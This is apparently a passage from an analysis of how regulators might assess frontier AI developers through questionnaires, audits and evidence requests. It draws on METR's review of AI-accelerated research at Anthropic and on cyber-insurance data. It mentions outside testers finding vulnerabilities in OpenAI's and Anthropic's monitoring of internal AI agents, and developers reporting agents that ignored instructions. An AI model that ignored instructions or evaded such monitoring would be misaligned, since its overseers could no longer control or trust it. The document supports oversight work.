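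Access to unreleased models provided evidence that a form about public products would have missed. The new estimate of 1.9 is only slightly higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had already published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The pattern over time is more informative, because the unreleased models' scores made it much less plausible that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. As Mowshowitz points out, one could argue this from the public models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October.

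A regulator could have asked about unreleased models on a form, and Anthropic could have answered, but the follow-up questions an investigator will need are much harder to write in advance. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. A regulator using a form would probably have received only the first answer.

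The assessment still leaves much uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR studied how fast Anthropic was moving, which is different from testing whether its safeguards work.

### The company's own account

METR also published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report on the same day. METR had seen the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

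In August, Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR's estimate instead compares recent progress with progress in an earlier period, when staff were already using some AI. Both statements could therefore be true, and a regulator who asked only whether AI had "doubled the speed of research" would not know which comparison the company had made.

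Timing also explains some of the difference. The August report covers events up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes, while METR's estimate is for October. But METR's criticism was about acceleration already under way when Anthropic wrote the report, so later events can't fully account for it.

Earlier, in its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) did not think the section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of its staff, and the problems with that survey included the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* treats the survey as only one of several pieces of largely nonpublic evidence.

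Staff estimates are poor evidence even when nobody has a reason to mislead. By October, Anthropic employees who answered informal polls on Slack said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and because one person's speed does not translate directly into a company's speed. In an earlier METR trial, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

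That trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the speed of research now. METR has also found it harder to repeat, because developers in the newer study avoided submitting some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI (METR, 2026). The original result is still a good reason to ask developers for measurements instead of impressions.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could tell readers what kind of access it had, that material was missing, and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. Because the public can't see that material, it has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

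Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but a company could also use it to hide almost anything embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page whether it has done so.

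A regulator that could demand the unredacted report would reduce the problem without giving competitors the details. Bank examiners do much the same, reading confidential records and keeping most of their findings private. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the information.

The terms of access are also changing. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments from this work without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture. McCandlish described the arrangement as separate from the November report. The arrangement comes close to the promise of non-interference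 on which all twelve companies had scored zero, but Anthropic could presumably end it.

### Do questionnaire answers predict breaches?

Ordinary cybersecurity has a longer record, because insurers ask firms about their defences and later see who makes a claim. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared hundreds of security self-assessments by American and Canadian organisations with its claims data. Organisations that used automated techniques to harden their systems, for example by removing unnecessary services and unsafe default settings, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Even organisations that used multi-factor authentication for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to have one.

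These answers clearly contain some information. The results are associations, however, and hardening may not fully explain them, because a firm that automates it probably also has a larger security team and better managers. The difference between the two controls is useful to anyone writing questions, because a plain "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" would group a firm that protects every system with one that protects a single system.

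International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, and then suffered a ransomware attack in 2022. After investigating, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only for its firewall, not for its servers, and sued to cancel the policy. The company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing cover is a strong reason to answer truthfully, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

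Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has two levels of certificate. For the basic one, a firm completes a questionnaire on five groups of controls and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires a test of the firm's systems. The UK government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. This is encouraging but probably overstates the scheme's effect, since firms that seek a certificate are likely to be more careful anyway.

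Researchers can also predict breaches without asking firms anything. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues trained a program on 258 features of organisations' networks that outsiders can measure, such as misconfigured servers and signs of malicious traffic. In tests against more than 1,000 reported incidents, the program identified 90 percent of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of those that did not.

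Even this accuracy would not let a regulator say which firm will have a breach. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms have one in a given year. The program would flag 90 of them, but also 10 percent (990) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged firms, or about 8 percent, would have a breach. An insurer can use such a prediction to set prices across thousands of customers, and a regulator could use it to decide which firms to inspect first.

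Nobody can repeat Marsh McLennan's exercise for catastrophic AI risk, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and there will hopefully never be enough catastrophes to analyse. Regulators could compare the answers with less serious events, such as broken safeguards, late incident reports and weaknesses that testers find. Collecting enough of them would take years, and a developer with good monitoring would report more problems than one that didn't look for them.

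### How thoroughly did somebody check?

An assessment is easier to interpret if readers know how much the assessor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, roughly as the better outside testers do today. Auditors at higher levels see more nonpublic information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which could make it suitable for checking compliance with an international treaty.

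Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels describe confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor at level 4 could be very confident that a developer's safety work is terrible. The tiers in a shared question set instead depend on how much harm a model could do. It would make sense to link the two, so that the most dangerous models get the most thorough checks.

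METR's assessment of Anthropic had deeper access than an ordinary test of a finished model, but it was far from level 4 because it lasted only eleven weeks and the company could withhold information. The annual audits in Illinois and in the draft federal bill could also be thorough or superficial, depending on what the auditor sees.

The same idea could apply to single answers. Suppose two developers both confirm that they monitor AI agents working inside the company, but one attaches a policy and the other has let outsiders attack its monitoring system. OpenAI did the latter when a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on its system. METR reports that they discovered several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found some. The second developer's answer would look worse than a clean policy document, but a regulator would learn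 much more from it about whether the monitoring works. Labelling each answer, for example as "self-reported", "records checked" or "tested by outsiders", would keep the first developer from getting more credit than the second.

### Answers written to the test

Once developers know how a regulator will score their answers, they can improve the answers without improving their risk management. Under SaferAI's criteria, a company's score can rise if its lawyers change "may" to "will", even if its engineers change nothing. Penalties for broken promises, as in the state laws, give lawyers a reason to write "may" instead, which can lower the score even if the engineers' work stays the same.

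Asking for evidence, especially records that staff produce for their own work, makes this harder. A policy is easy to rewrite, but inventing a year of access logs or a set of test results that several teams have used is much riskier. An auditor should also choose which records to inspect, since a company will pick good ones. This would not stop a determined liar, but it would catch ordinary optimism and neglect, which are probably more common. For example, a routine check of the classifier's output might have revealed the eleven-month classifier gap sooner.

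Comparing developers can reveal problems in answers that look fine by themselves. If four developers report dozens of cases in which agents ignored instructions and another reports none, the regulator should ask how that developer looks for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the same kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. The shared timing matters because models change so quickly. Comparison works less well if every developer has the same blind spot, such as the neglect of unknown risks that Stelling and colleagues found.

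The pace of AI development is a harder problem, because a yearly form could miss several generations of models. At least two unreleased Anthropic models finished training in the three and a half months after the cut-off date of the company's August report. Besides revising the questions, regulators need developers to update their answers when something important happens, such as when a new model starts to work with less human review. Most answers about the board or whistleblowing could stay the same until the next annual round.

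Even with frequent updates, a regulator would not know what a model can do unless somebody tested it, and tests have weaknesses too. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of how Anthropic judged the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, found that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It warned that slow evaluations by experts may become outdated as models improve, and criticised Anthropic for not having developed new automated evaluations for the more serious weapons threshold since at least 28 May.

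A question set could make such tests more useful by collecting information that testers can't get by talking to a model. Before the tests, a regulator could ask for a list of every model above a certain capability or compute threshold, including unreleased ones, and who can use each, since outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists. The regulator could also ask how many experts took part in the tests, whether they tested the model without its safeguards, and which results the developer left out of its public report.

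Afterwards, the regulator could ask what the developer did with the results. Suppose a test shows that a model gives serious help with a cyberattack. In its answers, the developer should name the person who received that result, the safeguard it triggered, and the date the safeguard started working. If the model went into wide internal use two weeks before that date, the regulator has found a failure of risk management that neither the test score nor the written policy would have revealed.
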